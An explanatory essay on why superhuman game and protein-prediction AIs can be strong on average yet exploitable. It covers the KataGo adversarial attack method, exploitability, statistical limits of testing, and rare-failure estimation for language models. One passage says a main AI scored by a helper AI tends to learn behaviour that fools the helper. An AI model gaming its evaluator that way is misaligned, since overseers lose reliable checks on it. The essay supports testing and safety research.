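# Average-case strength and worst-case reliability in superhuman narrow AI systems

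## What win rates and benchmark scores measure, and what they leave out

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as playing chess or Go or predicting the shape of a protein. People call it superhuman when it outperforms the best human experts at that task. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and in March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, by four games to one. Nobody can work out a protein's shape by looking at its chemical sequence, so researchers compare structure predictors such as DeepMind's AlphaFold with older software and with laboratory measurements. All these reputations are based on averages over many games or test proteins.

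A system can perform very well on average and still fail completely on a particular input. KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019, is stronger than AlphaGo was. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting they estimated to be far stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary is bad at Go, and a beginner on the research team beat it. Over about 2,300 games on a public Go server, it settled at roughly 17 kyu, a novice's rank, and KataGo would beat players of that rank almost every time.

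Chess engines come up in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users want, as systems that people already trust without understanding. In *The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 essay on scientific discoveries made by AI, Carter says people trust the engines because they are unquestionably better, even when their moves make no sense to a human. People may extend that reasoning to systems with more at stake, especially if most AI engineering now consists of training enormous networks without understanding them, as argued in the essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) gives a concrete reason for caution. Many alignment proposals have a helper AI score the behaviour of a main AI, which is trained to get higher scores. If some behaviour fools the helper,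 the main AI will tend to learn it, since fooling the helper can score as well as doing the task.

### Averages and minima

Write *s*(*f*, *x*) for the score that system *f* gets on input *x*, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success. In a game, *x* is an opponent and *s* is the chance of beating that opponent. For a structure predictor, *x* is a protein and *s* is some measure of accuracy. An input distribution *D* states how often each *x* occurs in a given test or use. Average-case performance is the expected score over *D*:

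$$A_D(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[s(f,x)]=\sum_x D(x)\,s(f,x)$$

Worst-case performance needs no frequencies, only a set *X* of allowed inputs:

$$W_X(f)=\min_{x\in X}s(f,x)$$

Two invented Go programs, P and Q, show how little the first number constrains the second.

| Kind of opponent | Share of games | P's win rate | Q's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary player, attacking style | 70% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
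| Ordinary player, defensive style | 28% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Player who knows a trick against Q | 2% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Average case | | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Worst case | | 0.98 | 0.00 |

If the trick player turns up in one game in a thousand instead of one in fifty, Q's average rises to 0.999 and Q looks clearly better than P. If half of all opponents use the trick, Q's average drops to 0.50, though neither program has changed in either case. An attacker is someone who can choose *D*, and can therefore lower the average to the minimum by putting all the weight on the worst input.

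Some disagreements over the word "superhuman" arise because people don't say whether they mean average-case strength or worst-case reliability. The organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship ended it in 2024 because "top programs are unbeatable by humans", as quoted by Carter, and few would dispute that for chess under normal conditions. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer of the KataGo attack, does not call Go programs superhuman, because strong human players can beat the strongest of them. Wang and colleagues use the word for average-case strength, which is the more common usage.

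### The game of Go and the programs that play it

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group, removing it from the board. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, and dead if it cannot escape capture, even while it is still on the board. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both, but cannot start with either because a stone there would have no liberties. The adversary's main method, the cyclic attack, is to capture a large ring-shaped group that KataGo's network wrongly rates as safe.

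In Go, two passes in a row end the game. Players score one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point they surround, and White gets a few extra points (6.5 in Wang and colleagues' matches) for moving second. The player with the higher score wins. Before scoring, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. Computer rules remove at most the stones that an algorithm can prove dead, and they count an empty region for one colour only if it touches no stones of the other. An uncaptured stone that any human player would call dead can therefore stop a large territory from counting.

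KataGo joins a neural network to a search. The network takes in the board and gives two main outputs. The policy output assigns each move a probability of being the one to play, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the position. (Writers often call these the policy network and the value network, though in KataGo they share most of their layers.) Monte Carlo tree search then looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. From a position *x* where the program is to move, the search steps to the move *c* with the largest value of

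$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here V̄(*c*) is the average value estimate over the positions already examined after *c*, π(*c*) is the policy probability, *S* is the number of positions examined so far at and below a point in the tree, and α balances the two terms. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability and that the search has examined little. On the opponent's turns the search uses the mirror image of the rule. When the allotted steps run out, the program usually plays the move it has examined most.

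The number of visits is the number of positions the search examines before each move, and more visits make play stronger. Unlimited visits would give perfect play, but ten million already take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. With any realistic number of visits, errors in both the policy and value outputs affect the search, because it barely explores moves with a tiny policy probability and relies solely on the value estimate wherever it stops.

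Training of this kind needs no human games. In self-play, the program plays against a copy of itself, then adjusts its policy output towards the moves that the search preferred and its value output towards the actual results. Better outputs make the search stronger, and the stronger search supplies better targets for the next round. Gleave and colleagues point out that the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner, so the difficulty rises at the right pace. Go looks well suited to turning average strength into worst-case strength, because the training opponent is always trying to win. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the real procedure learns from the positions that two copies of one program happen to reach. If both copies avoid a kind of position, it hardly appears in the training data, and a gross misjudgement of it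 adds almost nothing to the average training error.

### Elo ratings and the assumption of transitivity

A win rate belongs to a pair of players. To put many players on one scale, most game communities use Elo ratings, which give each player a single number *r*. On the scale familiar from chess, the model says that player *i* beats player *j* with probability

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400}}$$

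A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent is expected to win about 76% of their games. The figure is about 91% for a 400-point lead and about 99% for an 800-point lead. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser in proportion to how far the result was from the predicted probability, so an upset moves more points than an expected win.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the chess engine Stockfish a rating of 3700, against a human record of 2882, and calculates theoretical odds of 100 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Those odds follow from the rating model, but a rating measures relative skill within a given pool of players (*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, 2023), and engines and grandmasters mostly play in separate pools.

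A single rating per player can describe only a transitive game, in which A usually beats C if A usually beats B and B usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, and neither are the results among KataGo, its adversary and a human novice: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved that when no set of single ratings reproduces the true win probabilities, there are always at least two schedules of pairings for which the same players' Elo ratings tend towards different values. Their proof uses schedules in which exactly one chain of pairings links any two players, so that rating differences add up along the chain.

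In the Go example, the adversary's Elo rating depends on which opponent it plays. The adversary beat KataGo in 97% of games. Suppose that KataGo beats the novice in 99.9% of games and the novice beats the adversary in 90%. If the adversary plays only KataGo, its rating is about 600 points above KataGo's and 1,800 above the novice's. If it plays only the novice, its rating is about 380 points below the novice's and nearly 1,600 below KataGo's. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proposes a richer scheme that can represent cyclic games, but its scores are harder to interpret than Elo's and may not produce a ranking.

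The claim that KataGo is superhuman depends on transitivity, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated its rating through a chain of other programs, starting from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. On that scale, the KataGo network they attacked rates about 2,740 with no search, the level of a weak professional. It passes the best humans at around 128 visits, and at 512 its rating is 4,500, more than 600 points above the top human player of the time. Earlier work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. That may well hold among players who are all trying to play good Go, and the estimate is reasonable for them, but it does not guarantee that KataGo will beat a player who is not.

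### Exploitability

Game theory has a measure of worst-case play that does not depend on any pool of opponents. Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a fixed strategy π. The best response *b*(π) is the strategy that does best against π in particular. The value of the game, *v*\*, is what a player gets when both sides play perfectly. Exploitability is the shortfall from that value against the best response:

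$$e(\pi)=v^*-v(\pi,b(\pi))=v^*-\min_{\pi'}v(\pi,\pi')$$

Exploitability is the worst-case formula with opposing strategies as the inputs. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages it over the two seats. Computing it exactly requires searching the whole game tree, which is barely feasible for a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points and infeasible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰.

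Researchers therefore train an attacker and measure how often it wins. No attacker *a* can do better than the best response, so *v*\* − *v*(π, *a*) is a lower bound on the exploitability *e*(π). If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the players take each colour equally often, *v*\* is ½. KataGo scores 0.03 against an adversary that wins 97% of games, so its exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. A failed attack doesn't establish an upper bound, because a better attacker may exist.

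The exploitability that a trained attacker finds is only a lower bound, and it can be well below the true value. In Leduc poker, which is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, Timbers and colleagues' neural-network attacker recovered 86% of the true exploitability of a player who acts at random. In a much larger poker game, it recovered only 69% for a player who always calls, while a simple hand-written method recovered 99%. Their attacker also learned to beat an early version of a chess program they had trained, but could not beat versions with at least twice the training. They suspect this was because it never won a game to learn from. The chess program was itself no match for Stockfish above level 5 of its strength settings.

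Testing a system against very strong opponents doesn't show how badly it would lose to a best response, the strategy that does best against that particular system. In rock-paper-scissors, the perfect strategy is to choose at random, but it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while playing paper would win every round. Timbers and colleagues found the same in Leduc poker, where a nearly perfect program won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from a weak program.

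A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Telling them apart requires measuring how hard the winning line is to find, so the computation needed to train an attacker is part of the result. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

### How researchers score a predicted protein

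Protein structure predictors have no opponents, so their average performance is measured on benchmarks. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. A predictor such as AlphaFold takes the amino acid sequence, usually together with related sequences from other organisms, and outputs coordinates for the atoms. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 also take in other molecules, such as drugs, and predict where they bind. Researchers then lay the prediction over an experimentally measured structure to compare the two.

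RMSD, the root-mean-square deviation, is the typical distance between matching atoms after the best superposition. With *dᵢ* for the distance between the two positions of atom *i*, and *N* atoms,

$$\mathrm{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i^{\,2}}$$

The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre, which is roughly the width of a small atom. For a drug in its binding site, a common convention counts a prediction as correct if the RMSD is below 2 Å. Because RMSD squares the distances, one badly placed stretch can dominate it. The TM-score damps that effect. For a protein of *L* amino acids, using one atom for each, it is

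$$\mathrm{TM}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2},\qquad d_0=1.24\sqrt[3]{L-15}-1.8$$

again for the best superposition. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more usually means that the two structures have the same overall fold.

RMSD and TM-score both average over the amino acids in a single protein, so they can hide a large local error, much as a win rate can hide a lost game. Suppose a prediction for a chain of 100 amino acids places 99 of them perfectly and the last one 20 Å away. Its RMSD is about 2 Å and its TM-score about 0.99. A second prediction that misplaces every amino acid by 2 Å has the same RMSD but a TM-score of about 0.77. The first prediction has a much better TM-score, but it may be less useful for drug design if the misplaced amino acid is the one that binds the drug.

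AlphaFold also estimates how accurate its predictions are. Its confidence score, pLDDT, rates each amino acid from 0 to 100 by estimating how well the distances to neighbouring atoms will match the true ones. Users commonly treat values above 90 as very reliable and values below 50 as a warning. The same network produces the score, so the score can also be right on average but badly wrong on a particular protein.

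### Allowed inputs and failures

The worst case depends on which inputs are allowed. If every legal Go strategy is allowed, including a perfect player's, KataGo can surely be beaten, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They narrow the question with a threat model, which specifies what an attacker can see and do. Their adversary plays only legal moves, against a version of KataGo that does not learn between games. It can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read the network's weights. They also wanted the adversary to lose to players whom KataGo beats, since otherwise they might simply have built a better Go program. They object to the looser rules of a concurrent attack, which added two moves of the attacker's choosing to the board before KataGo replied, because anyone who can dictate an opponent's moves has easier ways to win.

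Measuring worst-case reliability also requires defining failure. An early adversarial program beat the Go AI KataGo by getting it to pass too soon, which lost the game under the computer rules KataGo was set to follow. Human players would have scored the same board as a win for KataGo, and some Go players denied that this was a real exploit.

For a structure predictor, the allowed inputs might be natural proteins, natural proteins with a few amino acids changed, or any string of amino acids. Failure might mean an RMSD above 2 Å at the binding site, or only such an error with a high confidence score. A model that is often wrong but always gives low confidence when it is wrong would fail often under the first definition and never under the second.

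## What can be inferred from games played and cases tested

A Go program that plays 1,000 games without a loss may still have a true loss rate above zero. A program that loses one game in 5,000 on average has an 82% chance of going unbeaten over 1,000 games. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record.

### The bound from a record without failures

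Let *p* be the chance of failure on each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because 0.05^(1/*n*) equals *e*^(−2.996/*n*), and *e*^(−*x*) is close to 1 − *x* when *x* is small. If the true failure rate were above *p*ₘₐₓ, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below *p*ₘₐₓ, since concluding that would also require a view about which failure rates were plausible before the test.

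For 1,000 games without a loss, the bound is 0.299%, or about one loss in 334 games. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 2,995,731 games without a loss. A single loss in *n* games raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so reaching one in a million would then take about 4.7 million games in all.

The program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) won all 13 of its rated games against Human.exe, the strongest Generals.io bot built without machine learning. The formula shows only that its loss rate is at most 20.6%, or about one game in five, which matches the paper's lower bound of 79% on the win rate.

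### A losing line that self-play almost never reaches

The bound applies to the average over whatever inputs the test used. Imagine a program that always loses if its opponent plays nine particular moves at the right moments. A copy of the program would choose each of those moves one time in ten, so in self-play the whole line turns up in one game in a billion. One side loses every self-play game, so count only losses by this line as failures. The chance of seeing at least one in a million games is

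$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.001$$

The tester will therefore almost certainly miss the line and report that such losses happen in at most three games per million. That bound is correct for self-play, where the true rate is 3,000 times lower, but an opponent who knows the nine moves wins every game. The tester would need about three billion self-play games to have a 95% chance of seeing the line at least once.

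How far a test result carries over to a different set of opponents depends on how much more common any input can become. If *D* is the input distribution in the test and *D*′ the one in use, then

$$p_{D'}\le r\,p_D,\qquad r=\max_x\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}$$

If no kind of game is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold. The opponent who knows the trick raises the frequency of one line of play from one in a billion to certainty, so the ratio *r* is a billion. Multiplying the tester's bound of three in a million by a billion gives 3,000, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

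### Dependent trials, changing inputs and unnoticed failures

Counting games as independent trials can make a record look much better than it is. Suppose ten people play 100 games each against a program and lose them all. If a person's style decides the result, so that each person either always or never beats the program, the test contains only ten independent trials. The bound is then 26% of people, rather than the 0.3% of games calculated by treating every game as independent. The same problem affects protein structure predictors when a benchmark contains many closely related proteins.

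The input distribution also has to stay as it was in the test. This is unlikely in games, because players study published games and repeat whatever worked. The system has to stay the same too. Strictly, testing has to start again after every retraining, unless the developer has a separate reason to think the new version fails no more often than the old one.

Finally, the bound assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice each one with probability *d*, the bound becomes about 3/(*dn*), so 1,000 trials with no observed failures give a bound of 3% when testers notice one failure in ten. A lost game is easy to notice, but a Go program's win–loss record doesn't show when it badly misjudged a group and still won, and a structure predictor's mistake is found only if someone measures the structure.

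### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered this problem for aircraft control software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the software would fail on average once every ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

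Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid such long testing. The first is to use reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers find and fix bugs, but they concluded that these models would also need infeasible amounts of testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by majority vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they fail together once in ten billion hours. But if just 1% of each version's failures are shared with the other, they fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Confirming that the overlap is small enough takes about as much testing as confirming the final failure rate directly. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had found that 27 separately written versions of one program failed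 on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. Suppose that the tester begins with no preference among failure rates λ. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the updated density for λ is *t*₀*e*^(−λ*t*₀), and the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

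$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

For *t* = *t*₀ this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing, about 114,000 years. A tester can get a stronger conclusion by starting confident that the system is reliable, but then most of the final confidence comes from that starting belief rather than the test. The belief needs its own support, perhaps from a proof or from long experience with very similar systems.

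*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If there are deaths, estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

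For cars, the average over ordinary roads is at least close to what people want to know, because other drivers are mostly not trying to make the car crash, whereas a Go program's opponents are trying to make it lose. Three billion games without a failure would establish a failure rate of at most one in a billion under the test's input distribution, but the nine-move line from the example above would still beat the program every time.

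### OpenAI Five's public games

Records against human opponents are more informative than self-play, since people bring ideas that the program does not have. OpenAI's program OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against it online. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Both events used a restricted version of the game with 17 of its more than 100 playable characters.

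The program is clearly strong on average. If the games are treated as independent trials, its 42 losses imply a loss rate below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence.

But the losses were clustered. All 42 came from only 29 teams, and a few of those teams won repeatedly. If the losses had fallen at random among teams that played equally often, nearly all of them would have come from different teams. Part of the clustering may be due to winning teams staying on to play more games. Even so, the overall loss rate of 0.6% could greatly underestimate how often a team that has found a way to win would win its next games. The players found these wins in four days, without access to the program's network. If OpenAI had stopped after the two games against the world champions, it would have had a record with no losses and no sign of the problem.

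### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid, build armies and try to capture the opponent's base. Each player sees only the squares next to their own territory. Straka and colleagues trained their agent by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, then entered one fixed version in the public one-on-one rankings for two months in 2026.

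The agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%). It won 88% against people rated below 80 on the site's scale and 70% against those rated 100 or more, and the 95% lower bound on its win rate was above 50% in every rating band. Including a few games played after the two months, it beat the two top-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. It finished first in all ten weekly standings, but Straka and colleagues point out that these are not independent tests, because each week's rating carries over from the last.

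How certain the agent's first place looks depends on the rating method. The agent came first in every recalculation of Elo ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in the period. But when the days of play were resampled, another player drew level or moved ahead 0.3% of the time with a setting that makes a rating reflect about the last 40 games, and 25% of the time with one that reflects about the last ten. Both calculations concern average strength among the players who happened to be on the site.

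Losing a fifth of its games does not show that the agent has an exploitable weakness. Even a perfect strategy would lose some games of Generals.io, because players have to guess at what they can't see. In a symmetric game, such a strategy guarantees an average score of one half against any opponent, so evidence of a weakness would be an opponent who beats the agent more than half the time over a long series. No opponent who played it at least ten times in the two months won more than half of their games. The closest won 9 and lost 12, which is too few games to tell whether that player would win more than half of a longer series, since the agent's true win rate against them could be anywhere from about 34% to 78%.

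The strongest evidence against an easily found exploit is that the player known as Mithraaaa had 256 games to look for one and lost 74% of them. But a person who is mostly trying to play well searches much less thoroughly than a program trained to find exploits, and Straka and colleagues do not describe training such a program. They deployed an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training rounds, partly in the hope that it could still handle opponents that the latest version no longer met in self-play. The averaged network beat the latest version by 32 Elo points at the end of training, but the two networks are closely related, so this result is little evidence of how well it would play against unfamiliar opponents.

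The agent's only loss in 23 games against an earlier learned bot, zero v3, came from a dropped connection. No analysis of the neural network would have predicted this loss, but for someone who relies on the whole system, it counts as a failure as much as a bad move does.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo and won two. Shin took Black and began with a handicap of two stones on the board, and KataGo received only half a point for moving second. In an interview published by Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse puts this head start at about 18 points.

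| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July 2026 | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July 2026 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July 2026 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The Korean newspaper report *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) gives the first result, and another, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), gives the second. The Chinese report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) gives the third. The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that KataGo also had to stop computing during Shin's turns.

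Nobody reported Shin using a known exploit, and Morse said the cyclic attack played no part. But Shin did plan his play around KataGo. In the second game he chose a long, complicated opening sequence that fills much of the board and leaves less room for a comeback. Morse thinks KataGo predicted that the complications would cause mistakes, whereas Shin had memorised the right replies by studying KataGo. In the third game he avoided fights and gave up a few points at a time to keep the position simple. This is ordinary strong play by someone who knows the opponent well, and it steers the games towards positions where a human can keep a lead.

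Three games are too few to measure average strength well, since two wins out of three are compatible with a true win rate for Shin of anything from 9% to 99%. The result was still surprising. Morse says that another Go program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its games against professionals who receive the same handicap. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10%, he would have had only a 2.8% chance of winning at least two of the three. Morse attributes the result to the organisers turning down the settings KataGo uses for handicap games. Those settings make it play more aggressively, on the assumption that its opponent searches less deeply.

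Judging by the margins, KataGo still seems to have been the stronger player. Shin began about 18 points ahead and won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo gained roughly 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third.

We can infer even less about the worst case from the match. A perfect player with an 18-point head start would almost certainly win, so the value of this game to KataGo, counting wins only, is almost certainly zero. Exploitability is the shortfall from that value, and KataGo cannot fall short of zero by losing. 观察者网 reported that Shin's chance of winning at the start of the third game was 99%. Such figures normally come from a Go program's estimate for a game between equal players, which is why this one can be so far from the roughly 10% of games that professionals win against FineArt from a similar start.

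PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. That can be true only of official matches, because much weaker players had already beaten it without a handicap by using the cyclic attack. Shin, the world's best player, needed two extra stones to win through good play rather than a trick of this kind.

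### Sampling the failures on purpose

Researchers have developed ways to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by counting. The oldest is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution *q*, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each result. With *f*(*x*) for the chance of failure on input *x*,

$$p=\sum_x D(x)f(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

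Suppose the tester knows about the nine-move line and plays 1,000 games, forcing the line in half of them and using normal self-play in the other half. Each forced game ends in a failure with a weight of two in a billion, so the estimate is (500/1,000) × 2 × 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, with a standard error of about 3% of that. Counting failures in normal self-play would take about a trillion games to reach the same precision.

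Suppose the program has a second losing line, unknown to the tester, which turns up in one self-play game in a million. The 500 normal games will almost certainly miss it. The tester then reports a failure rate of one in a billion, with a small error bar, when the true rate is a thousand times higher. The formula is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but nearly every individual test gives the same wrong answer. Only the 500 normal games provide evidence about unknown lines, and the zero-failure bound for those games is 0.6%.

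The method therefore depends on how well the tester guesses where the failures are. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) automated the guess by training a network to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail, then concentrated the tests on those conditions. A reliable agent fails too rarely to provide training examples, so they used failures of earlier, weaker versions from the same training run. When failure is partly a matter of chance, the best test distribution is proportional to *D*(*x*)√*f*(*x*), where *D*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in normal use and *f*(*x*) is the probability that the agent fails on it. The square root keeps the tests from concentrating too heavily on the inputs most likely to cause failure.

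They tested the method on a simulated walking robot and a simulated racing car. It found failures and estimated their rate orders of magnitude faster than random testing, taking minutes to hours instead of days. In some cases, random testing missed the failures even after using as much computation as the agent's whole training. The method assumes that a strong agent fails in the same kinds of situations as its weaker predecessors, only less often. That seems reasonable for a walking robot's falls. But the method would run few tests for a weakness that appears only late in training, or one that weaker versions didn't survive long enough in a game to reveal.

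Another approach breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. Webb and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, scored inputs by how close they came to making an image classifier fail. Their method keeps the inputs with the highest scores, makes small random changes to them, and repeats the process. It then multiplies the fractions kept at each stage to estimate the probability of failure. If one input in ten passes each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion, and each stage needs only a modest number of samples.

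A staged search for failures needs a score that rises as a game gets closer to failure. KataGo's own estimate of its winning chances would be a poor choice for finding the cyclic attack. The estimate would still be high when the trap was half built, so the early stages would discard those games.

### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

The methods above all need to reach a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared them with methods that do not. They asked how often small language models with one, two or four layers would rank a particular word fragment first, given random inputs from a precisely specified distribution. They chose fragments with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000, and established the true values by running each model about four billion times. They limited each estimation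 method to about 65,000 runs.

One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produce the rare output. The other extrapolated from the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs. One version splits the activity just before the output into two parts and treats them as statistically independent. It can then pair any sample of one part with any sample of the other, so 65,000 real samples give about four billion artificial ones, some of which produce the rare output even though no real sample did.

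Both groups did better than counting, and importance sampling did best. Extrapolation may still matter for failures that no search can find, such as one that depends on a secret password. But extrapolating requires assuming that the pattern in ordinary activity continues into the rare cases. If the network contains a separate mechanism that stays inactive on all the sampled inputs, the samples provide no evidence of it.

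Such an estimate could in principle show whether any input fails. If the failure probability were provably lower than the probability of each allowed input, no allowed input could fail. For an input of ten word fragments, each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, that probability is about 10⁻⁴⁷. The methods that Wu and Hilton tested worked at probabilities of around 10⁻⁹ and gave estimates rather than proofs.

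Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated across inputs. For each query in a test set, they estimated the probability *p* that a language model would respond with some unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and the interesting question is how large the largest will be among the far greater number of queries that users send after release. They rescaled each probability to

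$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and used a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line in ψ once ψ is large. Fitting the line to the highest scores in the test and extending it to a share of one in *N* gives a forecast of the worst query among *N*. The forecasts held up for as many as a thousand times more queries than the test contained.

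A line of this kind can predict failures that get steadily worse from one query to the next. It would miss a phrase that always works but occurs in one query in a million, because a test of a few thousand queries would probably not include it and the other queries would provide no evidence of it. Applied to a game program, the same method might predict the toughest of the next million ordinary opponents, but not an opponent who knows the nine-move line.

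Even a smooth curve can be hard to extend beyond the data it was fitted to. Straka and colleagues fitted one to the Generals.io agent's 1,069 games against humans to estimate the rating an opponent would need to win half the time. They got 132, with a 95% range from 120 to 151, although no human in those games was rated above 109. Using only the 488 games against opponents rated 90 or more, which are the most relevant, they got 123, with a range from 108 to 217.

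## Attackers trained to beat superhuman Go programs

Random testing and extrapolation both struggle to detect a losing line of play that ordinary opponents almost never reach. An attacker trained only to beat one particular opponent searches for such lines directly. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It is far stronger than any human, searches ahead before every move, and learned by playing an opponent that was always trying to win.

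### How the adversary learns

KataGo trains by self-play. Wang and colleagues instead froze KataGo and trained a new program, the adversary, on games against it, a method they call victim-play. The adversary learned only from positions where it was the one to move, because learning from KataGo's turns too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's network started with random weights. The threat model did not let the attacker read KataGo's weights, so it could not copy them, and a copy might have become a stronger Go player instead of finding weaknesses. A random player loses almost every game against KataGo, so the network could have learned almost nothing at first from wins and losses alone. But KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end of the game, which it can learn from lost games. The adversary's network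 had 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40, and evaluating a position with it took about a fiftieth of the computation.

The biggest change was to the tree search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find good replies, so it gives a low value to any trap that a good player would avoid. The adversary's search uses KataGo's own policy output to predict the replies. For a move that the adversary is considering, let *m* be a possible reply, *V*(*m*) the adversary's chance of winning after that reply, and π(*m*) the probability that KataGo's policy output gives it. With enough visits, the two kinds of search value the move at roughly

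$$\text{ordinary: }\min_m V(m)\qquad\qquad\text{adversary's: }\sum_m \pi(m)\,V(m)$$

Suppose a trap fails if KataGo defends and wins if it doesn't, and KataGo's policy output gives defending a 10% probability. An ordinary search values the trap at 0, while the adversary's search values it at 0.9.

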